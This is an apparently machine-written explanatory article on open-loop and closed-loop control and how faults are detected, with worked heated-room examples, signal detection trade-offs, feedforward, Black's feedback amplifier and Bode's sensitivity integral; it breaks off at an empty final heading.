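# Open-loop and closed-loop control, and how unanticipated failures are noticed in automated systems

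## Control, faults and detection: the basic terms

Automatic control is the use of machinery to keep a quantity such as temperature or speed near a desired value, or to take it through a desired sequence of values, without a person making each adjustment. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the usual division into open-loop and closed-loop control. In open-loop control, such as a heater on a timer, the controller does not use measurements of the quantity it controls. In closed-loop control, also called feedback control, the controller measures that quantity and uses the measurement to compute the next adjustment, as in a heater with a thermostat.

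Open-loop and closed-loop systems fail in different ways. An open-loop system continues its fixed sequence regardless of the result, while a closed-loop system uses feedback to correct many deviations, including some that could have shown an observer that a part was wearing out. The terms for describing these failures come from control engineering, reliability engineering and psychology, which do not always use them the same way.

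### A heated room

When an electric heater warms a room, the room is the *plant*, the thing under control. The heater is the *actuator*, the device that acts on the plant, and the *command* is the signal that sets the heater's power, from 0 to 100%. A thermometer is the *sensor*. The *controller* is the device that computes the command, and the *set point* is the temperature the occupants want, here 20 °C. Ordinary outside influences, such as cold weather or an open door, are *disturbances*.

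Writers define the plant differently. Pearson's chapter includes the actuator. *Intelligent Failure-Tolerant Control*, Stengel's 1990 overview of systems that keep working after parts of them break, counts sensors, actuators and computers as part of the control system and only the physical process as the plant. Under that narrower definition, a broken heater is a fault in the control system, and a cracked wall is a fault in the plant.

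It is 0 °C outdoors, and each 1% of command adds 0.4 °C to the room once temperatures have settled:

T = T_out + 0.4 × u

Here T is the room temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and u the command in per cent. A command of 50% therefore holds the room at 20 °C. The 0.4 would result, for example, from a heater that delivers 2,000 watts at full command in a room that loses 50 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. The temperature stops rising when the room loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it. Each 1% of command supplies 20 watts, which raises the final temperature by 20/50 = 0.4 °C. The 0.4 depends on both the heater and the room, so a change in either one alters it.

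The formula is a steady-state simplification. It gives the room's final temperature but not how the temperature changes over the hours before then, and it assumes that the heater's effect is exactly proportional to the command. Pearson's chapter makes the same simplification in its first worked example, a car's cruise control in which one degree of throttle changes the speed by 10 mph. The chapter adds that when the timing of the response is taken into account, feedback can make matters worse and even make a system unstable.

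A plant's true output can differ from the measured output, because a sensor measures conditions only where it is placed. A textbook from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) therefore draws the two as separate lines. In Pearson's example, a thermostat hangs near a roaring fire in the living room while a person working in the study is cold.

### Disturbance, fault and failure

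Suppose that the command stays at 50% and the thermometer settles at 15 °C. Any of three changes could produce this reading. The outdoor temperature may have fallen to −5 °C. One of the heater's four elements may have burnt out, so that each 1% of command adds only 0.3 °C instead of 0.4 °C. Or somebody may have left a window ajar, which raises the heat loss by a third and also reduces the effect of each 1% of command to 0.3 °C.

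The cold and the open window are disturbances, and the burnt-out element is a *fault*. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a list of definitions from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), describes a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable condition. A broken pane is a fault and a window opened for airing is not, because the design allows only for the open window. Both may let out the same heat, and a thermometer does not measure whether the design allows for the loss.

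A disturbance and a fault can also look alike in the equations. *Adaptive PD-like Fault Tolerant Controller for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) represents them as two unknown, bounded signals that enter the equations at the same point. They differ in that the disturbance is present in both healthy and faulty operation, while a diagnostic signal is supposed to reveal the fault. Stengel adds another possible cause, modelling error. The true figure for this room, for example, may never have been 0.4. He concludes that a system that tolerates failures has to distinguish between failures, disturbances and modelling errors and respond to each differently.

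A *failure*, in IFAC's list, is a permanent interruption of the system's ability to perform a required function under specified conditions. A fault can exist without causing a failure. The heater with three working elements can still raise the room 30 °C above the outdoor temperature, so with a higher command it can hold 20 °C on any day warmer than −10 °C. The fault may last through a mild winter and lead to a failure only on the first night colder than that. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) also distinguishes a fault, which is a state in which the system may keep doing its job less well, from a failure, which is an event.

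Many authors define "fault" and "failure" differently. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) follows the reliability engineer Rausand, for whom the failure usually comes first and the fault is the disabled state that results. Stengel uses "failure" only for components that break or misbehave, and "fault" for bad design as well. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts a software standard that defines a fault as the manifestation of an error in a program, but notes that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards and fields. IFAC's order is the most useful for examining who notices what, because it identifies a period when the fault exists but the function has not yet been lost.

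### Detection, diagnosis and correction

*Detection* means finding that something is wrong. *Diagnosis* means determining the kind, size and location of the problem, and when it appeared. *Correction* means restoring the function or limiting the damage.

If two thermometers on the same wall read 20 °C and 15 °C, we can detect a fault but can't diagnose which thermometer is wrong from the readings alone. Stengel describes the same problem in control systems that run two identical channels side by side, where comparing the channels shows that one has failed but not which. With a third channel, a circuit that always passes on the middle value can keep any single failed channel from controlling the plant.

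*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) formally distinguishes fault detection from fault identification. It lists every way the system can fail and marks each entry 1 if that failure is present and 0 if it is absent. Detection means determining whether any entry is 1, and identification means determining which entries are 1. With ten entries, there are 1,024 possible answers to the identification problem. The method assumes that the designers know the possible failures, which the paper calls harmless because one can always add an entry for an "unknown failure mode". That entry does complete the list, but it doesn't describe the failure, so designers still have the practical problem of working out which measurement should change it from 0 to 1.

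Detection also takes time. *Finding faults* (2021), a review of fault diagnosis in industrial systems, gives the term *fault latency* for the time between when a fault occurs and when the device's fault management recognizes it. If the heater's element burns out in October and the alarm comes in January, the latency is three months.

Correction can begin before a fault has been detected or located. In *Improved sensor fault detection, isolation, and mitigation using multiple observers approach*, Wang, Anand and colleagues (2017) switch between several estimates of the plant's condition, some of which leave out a particular sensor, while they are still searching for the faulty one, because the plant may be in danger during the search. An ordinary feedback controller corrects without detecting the fault at all. It raises the command to the weakened heater and brings the room back towards 20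 °C, so the burnt-out element may never be noticed.

A failure can be detected by the controller, a separate monitoring device or a person. The controller already holds the command and the measurement and, as Stengel points out, can compare the expected response with the actual one. A separate monitor might be a frost alarm with its own thermometer. Stengel credits such monitors with a fast and direct response to specific failures, but no set of them covers every failure, and the monitors can fail too. A person may notice a failure by feeling cold, hearing an odd noise or looking at the electricity bill. Stengel would rely on a human operator, with a backup system on standby, where enough cues warn the operator and the effects of the failure develop slowly enough to leave time to intervene.

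### What "unanticipated" can mean

Designers anticipate a failure by listing it and usually adding a check for it. A failure can escape this preparation if its kind was never listed. A listed failure can still surprise everyone when it occurs. A system can also fail while every part works as specified, because the specification is wrong.

The distinction between an event that comes at an unexpected moment and an event of a kind nobody had listed goes back to Zvi Lanir, who studied the 1973 surprise attack on Israel. He called the first a *situational surprise* and the second a *fundamental surprise*. *Don't Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* gives the example of a lottery, where winning with a ticket you bought is a situational surprise and winning without having bought one is a fundamental surprise. Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, set out Lanir's criteria.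 A fundamental surprise refutes basic beliefs about how things work, nobody can say in advance what to watch for, and learning from it is hard. Advance information would have averted a situational surprise, whereas in the fundamental case the information itself would have been the surprise.

Wears and Webb's own case contains both. A large teaching hospital lost nearly all its computer systems for 67 hours after a piece of network hardware failed. This was situational, because the hospital had been through a total outage 13 years before. But when staff replaced the part, a second, independent hardware failure and software modules that nobody knew were there kept the system from restarting. The modules were left over from a half-abandoned project to make the system more dependable. After staff fixed the second hardware failure, they found that the same project had changed the permissions on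 the start-up files, so that no one in the IT department could alter them. The department had believed that it understood its own systems and could maintain them. Wears and Webb found that the hospital collected 104 lessons from the outage, most of them local and technical, but the more disturbing lesson, that this belief was wrong, hardly spread beyond the IT department. Hardware failure was the first explanation available, and it was hard to replace.

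Pearson's chapter gives two examples of a wrong specification. In the first, one author renovated his kitchen and put the new ovens against a wall that has the thermostat on its other side. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the thermostat measures the warm wall, so the furnace stays off and his study gets cold. The second is an anecdote about a new worker in a nitroglycerin factory who was told to "keep that reading below 300°" and whose supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap. The thermostat, furnace and thermometer all worked properly. By IFAC's definition there may be no fault in such a case, since no property has left its permitted range, and a detector that compares the system with its specification would find no discrepancy. Stengel sets improper design aside as a separate issue.

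Unlisted kinds of failure and wrong specifications are the main concern in asking how people notice failures that the designers did not foresee. A listed failure that occurs at an unexpected moment at least has a check in place, although the check may not work, or nobody may act on it in time.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Every detector, human or machine, has to turn an uncertain reading into a yes or a no. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, has terms for the four possible outcomes. When there is a fault, an alarm is a *hit* and silence is a *miss*. When there is no fault, an alarm is a *false alarm* and silence is a *correct rejection*. The *threshold*, or criterion, is the reading at which the detector switches from no to yes.

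In the heated room, the command stays at 50% but the heater loses a tenth of its output, so the average temperature falls from 20 °C to 18 °C. With or without the fault, sunshine, draughts and visitors scatter the readings around the average. We assume the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C. An alarm sounds whenever a reading is below a threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms, as a share of healthy readings | Misses, as a share of faulty readings |
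|---|---|---|
| 19.5 °C | 31% | 7% |
| 19 °C | 16% | 16% |
| 18 °C | 2% | 50% |
| 17 °C | 0.1% | 84% |

Healthy and faulty readings overlap, so lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and raising it has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors requires better evidence, such as the average of several readings. The average of four independent readings has half the scatter of a single reading, and a threshold of 19 °C then gives a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of about 2% each. However, collecting four readings delays detection, and readings taken in the same cold spell are hardly independent.

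Where the threshold should lie depends on more than the readings. MITRE's *Lessons Lost the Watching*, a review of research on vigilance, lists the ingredients: the probabilities of noise and signal, P(N) and P(S), the values of correct rejections and hits, V(CR) and V(H), and the costs of false alarms and misses, C(FA) and C(M). The standard formula combines them as

β = [P(N) / P(S)] × [V(CR) + C(FA)] / [V(H) + C(M)]

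where β is the number of times likelier a reading must be with a fault than without one before an alarm is worth sounding. Suppose that one reading in a hundred comes from a faulty heater, that both errors cost the same and that correct answers earn nothing. Then β is 99, the best threshold for the room is about 16.7 °C, and the alarm misses some 90% of the faulty readings. If a miss costs a hundred times as much as a false alarm, β drops to about 1 and the threshold rises to 19 °C. Rare faults thus push a sensible designer towards a detector that is nearly always silent, unless a miss is very expensive. False alarms have real costs too: Stengel warns that these "nuisance trips" take working equipment out of service and end missions early.

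The yes-or-no scheme is a simplification, because a fault can be partial. A heater that has lost 3% of its output, for example, is slightly faulty. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, therefore let an event count partly as a hit and partly as a miss. They intend the method for human detectors, machines and the two in combination. *Systems with Human Monitors* models an automatic alarm and the person who checks it as two detectors whose errors are partly correlated. It shows that the threshold at which the alarm performs best alone, which designers usually choose, is not the best threshold for the pair.

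All these calculations need a description of the fault. For a failure that nobody listed, P(S) and C(M) have no values, and the miss rate is unknown because there is no distribution of faulty readings to calculate it from. The designer can still choose the false-alarm rate, because it depends only on healthy readings.

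## Open-loop control: what a fixed sequence can and cannot notice

One machine can measure one result and ignore another, so calling its control open-loop or closed-loop means first saying which result is in question.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, publishes an online vocabulary called Electropedia. Its entry *open-loop control* (2013) describes a process in which input variables influence output variables according to the laws of the system, usually along a path that does not lead back to the input. Its entry *closed-loop control* (2013) requires the measurement to take place "continuously or sequentially". The practical test is whether a different measured value of a given quantity would change the next command.

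### Timers, toasters and traffic signals

A timer that switches a boiler on at six and off at nine fits Electropedia's definition of *time-oriented sequential control* (2013), in which each step begins at a fixed time. It is open-loop with respect to room temperature because the boiler runs for the same three hours whether the day is mild or freezing. Many boilers also have a thermostat that keeps the circulating water at a set temperature, such as 60 °C. This part is closed-loop with respect to the water, but the house can still be far too cold when the water is at the right temperature.

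Toronto Metropolitan University's *Types of Control Actions* lists a toaster as a simple example of open-loop control. In the usual design, the dial sets a time and nothing measures the colour of the bread, so a frozen slice comes out pale. A cook who sees the pale slice and turns up the dial supplies feedback, but only in time for the next slice. The same list includes the programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that runs factory machines. This classification is too broad, because such a computer can run either a timed sequence or a feedback loop, depending on its program.

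A fixed-time traffic signal is a timer with a more elaborate plan. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) describes how towns used such plans. Each plan sets when the lights turn green and red within a cycle of 40 to 120 seconds, and runs for between 15 minutes and several hours. Engineers calculate separate plans for the morning peak, the evening peak and the hours between, and sometimes for a football match, but they can only plan for conditions they foresee. Unless the streets have vehicle detectors, the computer has no information about current traffic, so the sequence stays the same even when a crash blocks a junction.

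Fixed signal plans can perform only modestly worse than responsive control while they are up to date. SCOOT, a system that adjusts signals using detectors in the road, reduced delay by about 12% on average compared with up-to-date fixed plans, according to a survey of 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry by the laboratory that led its development. *The Evolution of Urban Traffic Control* (Hamilton, Waterson and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1986 finding that fixed plans degrade by about 3% a year, and reports that Toronto once estimated that updating all its plans would take 30 person-years. The controller runs an outdated plan the same way it runs a new one, because it has no record of the extra delay to drivers.

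### A heater that loses a fifth of its output

In the heated room it is 0 °C outdoors and the command stays fixed at 50%. The heater now loses 20% of its output, so each 1% of command adds 0.32 °C instead of 0.4 °C:

T = 0 + 0.32 × 50 = 16 °C

The controller does not detect the fault. Its command stays at 50%, so a panel that displays the command looks normal, but the occupant feels the full 4 °C drop. Open-loop control therefore neither corrects the fault nor hides its effect on the temperature. The occupant can restore 20 °C by raising the command to 62.5%, but only after noticing the cold.

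Even when nothing hides the effect of a failure, it can go unnoticed, as when a holiday home goes cold while it is empty. If someone is home, they may notice the cold but blame the weather and put on a jumper.

### Feedforward from an outdoor thermometer

An outdoor thermometer can take most of the weather out of the problem. The controller reads the outdoor temperature and computes the command that a healthy heater would need:

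u = (20 − T_out) / 0.4

At 0 °C this gives 50%, and at −10 °C it gives 75%. This is *feedforward*, which UC Santa Barbara's *Feedforward and Ratio Control* describes as measuring important disturbances and acting before they upset the process. It is open-loop with respect to room temperature, because a cold room does not change an outdoor thermometer's reading. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Feedforward Control*, no corrective action follows if the controlled variable strays from its set point.

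The same 20% fault looks different under the two kinds of open-loop control:

| Outdoor temperature | Fixed 50%, healthy heater | Fixed 50%, faulty heater | Feedforward, healthy heater | Feedforward, faulty heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 °C | 26 °C | 20 °C | 18 °C |
| 0 °C | 20 °C | 16 °C | 20 °C | 16 °C |
| −10 °C | 10 °C | 6 °C | 20 °C | 14 °C |

With feedforward, the faulty room is always short by a fifth of the rise it needs, so the shortfall grows as the weather gets colder. The shortfall is also easier to recognize. Under a fixed command, a healthy room ranges from 10 °C to 30 °C with the weather, which makes a loss of 4 °C hard to distinguish from normal variation. A healthy room under feedforward stays at 20 °C, so a reading of 16 °C points to a fault or to some disturbance that the outdoor thermometer does not measure, such as an open window. Because feedforward reduces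 the scatter in healthy readings, a detector can miss fewer faults without raising more false alarms.

Feedforward control depends on the model and on one more sensor. If the sun warms the outdoor thermometer to 10 °C on a freezing day, the command falls to 25% and the room to 10 °C. Skogestad (2009), in *Feedback*, simulated an error in the model. His feedforward controller cancelled a disturbance perfectly when the plant responded as the model predicted, but made only half the correction when the plant responded half as strongly. When the plant responded twice as strongly, the controller overcorrected, and the result was as bad as no control, in the opposite direction. Neither change had much effect on a feedback controller on the same plant. Engineers therefore normally combine the two, as UC Santa Barbara notes, using feedforward to reduce the effect of measured disturbances and feedback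 to deal with what remains.

### A machine that waits for a switch

A drilling machine pushes a workpiece into position, drills a hole and ejects the piece. A *limit switch* at the end of the pusher's travel closes when the pusher presses against it, and the drill does not start until the switch has closed. This machine is harder to classify as open-loop or closed-loop than the toaster, because the timing of the next command depends on a measurement.

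The IEC counts the machine as open-loop. It fits Electropedia's definition of *process-oriented sequential control* (2013), in which the move to the next step depends on the state of the controlled system, and Electropedia's *sequential control* (2013) places all such sequences under open-loop control. The reason appears to be the one given in Electropedia's *open action* (2013), which says that action can remain open even where the path is closed, if the output influences the input only under certain conditions that do not act permanently. The switch affects the machine at only one moment in each cycle.

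The definition used here applies to each result separately. The machine is closed-loop with respect to the pusher's arrival, because the motor keeps pushing until the pusher reaches its target and then stops. It is open-loop with respect to the hole, because the sequence carries on even if a blunt drill leaves the hole too shallow or the pusher travels the full distance with no workpiece in front of it. The IEC's label describes the sequence as a whole, but is less useful for predicting which failures the machine will respond to.

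If the pusher jams, a machine that relies on a timer drills in the wrong place. The machine with the switch stops and waits, which an operator can easily see. However, the switch detects only failures that keep it from closing, and if it sticks closed, it can't detect those either.

Other systems take several actions between measurements. A control theory tutorial at Austria-Forum describes a controller that takes a reading, computes a series of future commands and applies several of them before it measures again. The tutorial calls this "partial feedforward mode". The controller uses feedback to correct itself at each new measurement but runs open-loop in between, so a fault that begins just after one reading goes uncorrected until the next. An AI system also runs open-loop when it carries out a long plan without checking the result of each step.

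### When open loop is the better choice

Open-loop control needs no sensor, which would cost money and could fail. A University of Illinois course lists lower cost and easier implementation as advantages. According to Lund University's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), feedback feeds measurement noise into the system and may make it unstable, two problems that open-loop control avoids.

Feedback is most likely to cause instability when a command's effect takes time to show up in the measurement. In Skogestad's simulations, the feedback controller normally responded within about one second. It tolerated an added delay of one second, began to oscillate at two and became unstable at three, because it was correcting for conditions that had already changed. The same delays had little effect on the feedforward controller. Open-loop commands cannot destabilize a plant that is stable by itself, but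 stabilizing an unstable plant requires feedback, as Skogestad points out.

Sometimes there is no usable measurement. UC Santa Barbara gives the example of a tank that blends two liquids, where an instrument measures the concentration of the first liquid but not that of the mixture. A feedforward controller can still calculate how much of the second liquid to add:

w₂ = w₁ × (x_sp − x₁) / (x₂ − x_sp)

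Here w₁ and w₂ are the flow rates of the two liquids, x₁ and x₂ are their concentrations, and x_sp is the concentration wanted in the mixture. If the first liquid is a 10% solution flowing at 100 kg a minute and the second is a 60% solution, the controller adds 25 kg of the second a minute to make a 20% mixture. If the first liquid weakens to 8%, the controller adds 30 kg a minute instead, and the mixture stays at 20%. But if a supplier delivers the second liquid at 50% instead of 60%, the mixture at the original settings drops to 18%. The controller does nothing, and someone has to test the product to find out.

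### Errors that add up

The faulty heater leaves the room 4 °C too cold. A colder room loses less heat, so the temperature settles at this new level and the error stops growing. Other plants have nothing that limits the error in this way.

*Dead reckoning* is the practice of estimating a ship's position from its last known position and its speed, heading and time under way. The crew can hold the compass heading accurately through closed-loop control, but a ship that steers by dead reckoning alone is open-loop with respect to position. If a current the crew hasn't allowed for pushes the ship sideways at half a knot, it will be half a nautical mile off its track after an hour and 12 nautical miles off after a day. A constant speed error e produces a position error of e × t after time t, and nothing in the method reduces it.

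Random errors add up more slowly because they partly cancel, but the typical total still grows without limit. If each hour's estimate is typically off by half a mile along the track, ahead or behind independently of the other hours, the typical error after n hours is 0.5 × √n miles, or about 2.4 miles after a day.

A stepper motor, which turns by a fixed angle for each electrical pulse, has the same weakness. If a motor with 200 steps to a turn skips ten of them under a heavy load, it stays 18° behind, even though the controller has counted its pulses correctly. Many machines therefore drive the moving part back to a limit switch at startup and set the count to zero there. A ship's crew similarly corrects its estimated position by taking a fix from a landmark or a satellite. The fix can be wrong, though, and ships have run aground while navigating on a false position.

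Hunt and colleagues had to deal with this problem in SCOOT, whose detectors are well upstream of the traffic lights. The computer estimates each queue by adding the vehicles that have crossed the detector and subtracting those that should have left on green. This estimate can be wrong because some vehicles park or turn off before they reach the lights, and the real queue may clear at a different rate from the one specified. The designers therefore added checks against other evidence. For example, if traffic is standing on the detector before the estimated queue is long enough to reach it, the estimate is probably too low.

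### The wasp that repeats its inspection

The best-known example of a fixed sequence in an animal is the nesting routine of a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. In the version the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the nest, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the nest again. One wasp supposedly did this forty times. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous in cognitive science, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

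Even as Wooldridge tells it, the wasp's sequence is not purely open-loop, because her actions depend on where the cricket is. If it were, she would come out and make dragging movements at an empty entrance, but she finds the cricket and puts it back. In the story, she makes no use of the fact that she has just inspected the nest. She resembles the drilling machine, which checks one condition before each step and does not count how often it has had to start again.

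The wasps also behaved less consistently than the story suggests. In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Keijzer (2013) traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre then tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials, and a third group that behaved like the first. He treated the wasps that broke the pattern as a minority. George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists, found that a related wasp gave up the extra inspection after they had moved her prey four times on each of two days and seven times on another. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although it appears directly after Fabre's in the popular science book that was probably his source.

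Jane Brockmann's 1985 study provides the most systematic figures in Keijzer's account. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to 15 different places around the nest. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the pattern by dragging the prey in, five gave up searching and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition is therefore real and fairly common, which is consistent with Keijzer's criticism. He objects to the claim that it is universal and endless, and to using it as evidence about insects in general.

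The visit may also have a purpose other than inspection. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, observed that some turn round inside the burrow and come out facing the prey, ready to grasp it. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and re-entering the nest was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards. If either explanation is right, the wasp has a reason to go in again each time the prey has moved, and the repetition seems pointless only if we assume she is checking the nest.

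## Closed-loop control: what feedback corrects and where it stops

A closed-loop controller for the heated room needs the indoor thermometer and a rule that turns its reading into a command. A simple rule keeps the 50% that suits a day at 0 °C and adds K percentage points of command for each degree the room is below 20 °C:

u = 50 + K × (20 − T)

Engineers call this *proportional control*. Each point of command adds 0.4 °C to the room, so a shortfall of one degree produces a correction of 0.4 × K degrees. The factor 0.4 × K is the *loop gain*, L, by which the loop multiplies a deviation in one trip from the thermometer through the controller, heater and room and back. With K = 22.5, L is 9.

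### How much of a disturbance remains

Suppose the outdoor temperature changes by d degrees, and let x be the room's final deviation from 20 °C. The deviation is the sum of the disturbance and the correction, which is L times the deviation with the opposite sign:

x = d − L × x

Solving for x gives

x = S × d, where S = 1 / (1 + L)

S is the *sensitivity function*, the fraction of the disturbance's effect that remains under feedback. If the outdoor air falls from 0 °C to −5 °C, a fixed command of 50% lets the room cool from 20 °C to 15 °C. With feedback and L = 9, S is 0.1, so the room cools by only 0.5 °C, to 19.5 °C.

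Proportional control cannot remove that last half degree of error, because the error produces the extra 11.25 percentage points of command. If the room returned to 20 °C, the command would drop back to 50% and the room would cool again. A higher gain makes the error smaller but never zero. Without the fixed 50%, the same controller would hold the room at only 18 °C on an ordinary day at 0 °C. *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook (Åström and Murray, 2008), notes that engineers call this fixed part the "reset" and that someone has to adjust it by hand.

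*Integral action* makes the adjustment automatically. The controller keeps adding to the command while the room is too cold and subtracting while it is too warm, so the command stops changing only when the error is zero. At −5 °C outdoors, the command settles at 62.5%, with the room at 20 °C. Åström and Murray give a short proof that this works in general. If the room settled with a constant nonzero error, the accumulated correction would keep growing and the command would keep changing, so the room would not have settled. The proof assumes that a steady state exists, but not that the plant responds in proportion to the command.

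Feedback also corrects for changes in the plant. The right-hand column shows the heater that has lost a fifth of its output:

| Control | −5 °C outdoors, healthy heater | 0 °C outdoors, faulty heater |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed command | 15 °C at 50% | 16 °C at 50% |
| Proportional, K = 22.5 | 19.5 °C at 61% | 19.5 °C at 61% |
| Integral action | 20 °C at 62.5% | 20 °C at 62.5% |

Most industrial controllers combine proportional and integral action. Åström and Murray simulate a car with such a controller and vary its mass from 1,000 to 3,000 kg, as passengers or a trailer might. When the driver raises the set speed from 25 to 30 metres per second, the car reaches the new speed in about five seconds at every mass, even though the controller is not given the car's mass.

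### Black's amplifier

In 1927, Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, used the same property to build accurate amplifiers from inaccurate parts. Long telephone lines needed many amplifiers in a row, so small errors in each one added up to large errors over the whole line. The amplifiers used vacuum tubes, whose amplification varied with battery voltage. The tubes also distorted the signal, which caused interference between calls sharing a line.

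Black built an amplifier with far more amplification than he needed and fed part of the output back to oppose the input. If the tubes amplify a signal μ times and the feedback circuit returns a fraction β of the output, the loop gain is μ × β and the overall amplification is

A = μ / (1 + μβ)

When μβ is large, A is close to 1/β, so the tubes hardly affect it. With μ = 10,000 and β = 0.01, for example, A is 99. If the tubes lose half their amplification, A falls only to 98.

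*Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) describes amplifiers with 40 decibels of excess gain, a factor of 100 in voltage. When the supply voltage rose from 240 to 260 volts, their amplification changed by less than 0.01 decibels, compared with about 0.7 for a conventional design. Bell tested the system at Morristown, New Jersey, with seventy amplifiers in a row. If seventy conventional amplifiers all drifted by 0.7 decibels in the same direction, the signal's power at the far end would change by a factor of nearly 80,000. With a drift of 0.01 decibels each, it would change by less than a fifth.

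The improvement applies to the tubes but not to the feedback circuit. Black shows that a change in β passes almost fully into the result, so it helps to make that circuit from simple, stable components. The thermometer plays the same role in the heated room, so feedback does not correct its errors.

### Correcting too late

High loop gain can make a feedback system unstable. Black warns that a feedback amplifier will "sing", or oscillate by itself, unless its designer controls the timing of signals around the loop, even at frequencies far outside its intended range. Åström and Murray give the everyday example of a microphone that howls when someone turns up the amplification too far.

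The heated room can oscillate too. Suppose the controller reads the thermometer, changes the command by K points for each degree of error, and waits for the room to settle before reading again. This is integral action in steps. Each correction changes the room temperature by 0.4 × K degrees per degree of error, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.4 × K. After the outdoor air falls to −5 °C, the thermometer shows:

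| Correction per degree | Error multiplied each step by | Successive readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.6 | 15, 17, 18.2, 18.9 °C |
| 2.5 points | 0 | 15, 20, 20, 20 °C |
| 6 points | −1.4 | 15, 27, 10.2, 33.7 °C |

At 1 point per degree, the error shrinks by 40% each step. At 6 points, the controller overcorrects each time, so the error changes sign and grows by 40% each step. The threshold is 5 points, where the temperature keeps swinging above and below the target by the same amount.

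A longer delay lowers this limit. If each reading reaches the controller one step late, the limit falls from 5 points per degree to 2.5. A correction of 2.5 points per degree, which was perfect before, now produces temperatures of 15, 15, 20, 25, 25 and 20 °C, and then the cycle repeats. When the room reaches 20 °C, the controller is still responding to the reading of 15 °C, so it adds heat that the room no longer needs.

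The proportional controller with 22.5 points per degree would fail on the one-step schedule because each step would multiply the deviation by −9. It can hold 19.5 °C only if it adjusts the command continuously while the room responds. The formula for S gives the room's final temperature if it settles, but can't be used to check whether it will.

### Less sensitivity here, more there

A stable loop can still worsen the effect of some disturbances. If the outdoor temperature alternates between 2 °C and −2 °C from one step to the next, the room swings between 18 and 22 °C with a fixed command. With stepwise corrections of 1 point per degree, it swings between 17.5 and 22.5 °C. With 2.5 points per degree, the setting that removes a lasting cold spell in one step, it swings between 16 and 24 °C, twice as much as with the fixed command. The swings grow because the weather has reversed by the time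 a correction takes effect, so the correction adds to the disturbance.

Hendrik Bode, another Bell engineer, found that this trade-off follows a general law. Engineers describe a varying disturbance by its frequencies, with slow weather changes at the low end and rapid draughts at the high end. At each frequency ω, |S(jω)| is the factor by which feedback multiplies the disturbance's effect. For a stable plant and controller, *Bode's sensitivity integral* is

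∫ ln |S(jω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces a disturbance and positive where feedback amplifies it, so the two areas must cancel. Suppose feedback cuts disturbances to a tenth over some band of frequencies. It must then amplify them elsewhere, for example tenfold over another band of equal width, or by 78% over a band four times as wide. Control engineers call this the "waterbed effect", because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises it elsewhere.

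The law applies to a stable closed loop in a linear system with one input and one output whose properties do not change over time. The loop gain must also fall off at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω². *Lecture 16* of an MIT course (Frazzoli, 2011) shows that if it falls off only as fast as 1/ω, the integral for a stable plant and controller is negative, so the total reduction exceeds the total amplification. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the integral to how much faster the closed loop is than the open loop. A room that warms gradually, with an instant heater and thermometer and continuous proportional control, has a loop gain that falls off as 1/ω, and feedback never amplifies a disturbance there. Real heaters and thermometers add lags that normally restore the full trade-off.

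If the plant is unstable by itself, the right-hand side is positive:

∫ ln |S(jω)| dω = π × Σ Re(p)

The sum is over the *unstable poles* p of the plant and controller, and the real part Re(p) is the rate at which the corresponding motion grows if uncorrected. When there are such poles, feedback has to amplify disturbances more than it reduces them, and a faster instability makes the excess larger.

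Stein (2003), a longtime control engineer at Honeywell, compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but cannot get rid of it. He argues that because hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, the designer has to fit all the dirt below that limit, and cannot spread it over an infinite range of frequencies in a layer too thin to matter, as theory would allow.

Stein's example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions, an uncorrected pitching motion would double about every 0.12 seconds. He assumed that the hardware was usable up to 40 radians per second and calculated that any controller with the desired performance would amplify some disturbances by at least about 75%. Several teams had tried to design a better one, and they argued heatedly before accepting that the limit was unavoidable. The aircraft flew only after its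 sponsors relaxed the usual safety margins.

Grauer (2025) rechecked this analysis at NASA in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. He disputes Stein's reasons for the figure of 40, partly because the aircraft's structure starts to flex at about 70 radians per second. But his detailed models support the view that the design was marginal. In the most unstable condition they cover, the main control system amplifies some disturbances by a factor of 2.7. Its phase margin, a measure of how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, is 35°, below the usual military requirement of 45°.

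### When the command reaches its limit

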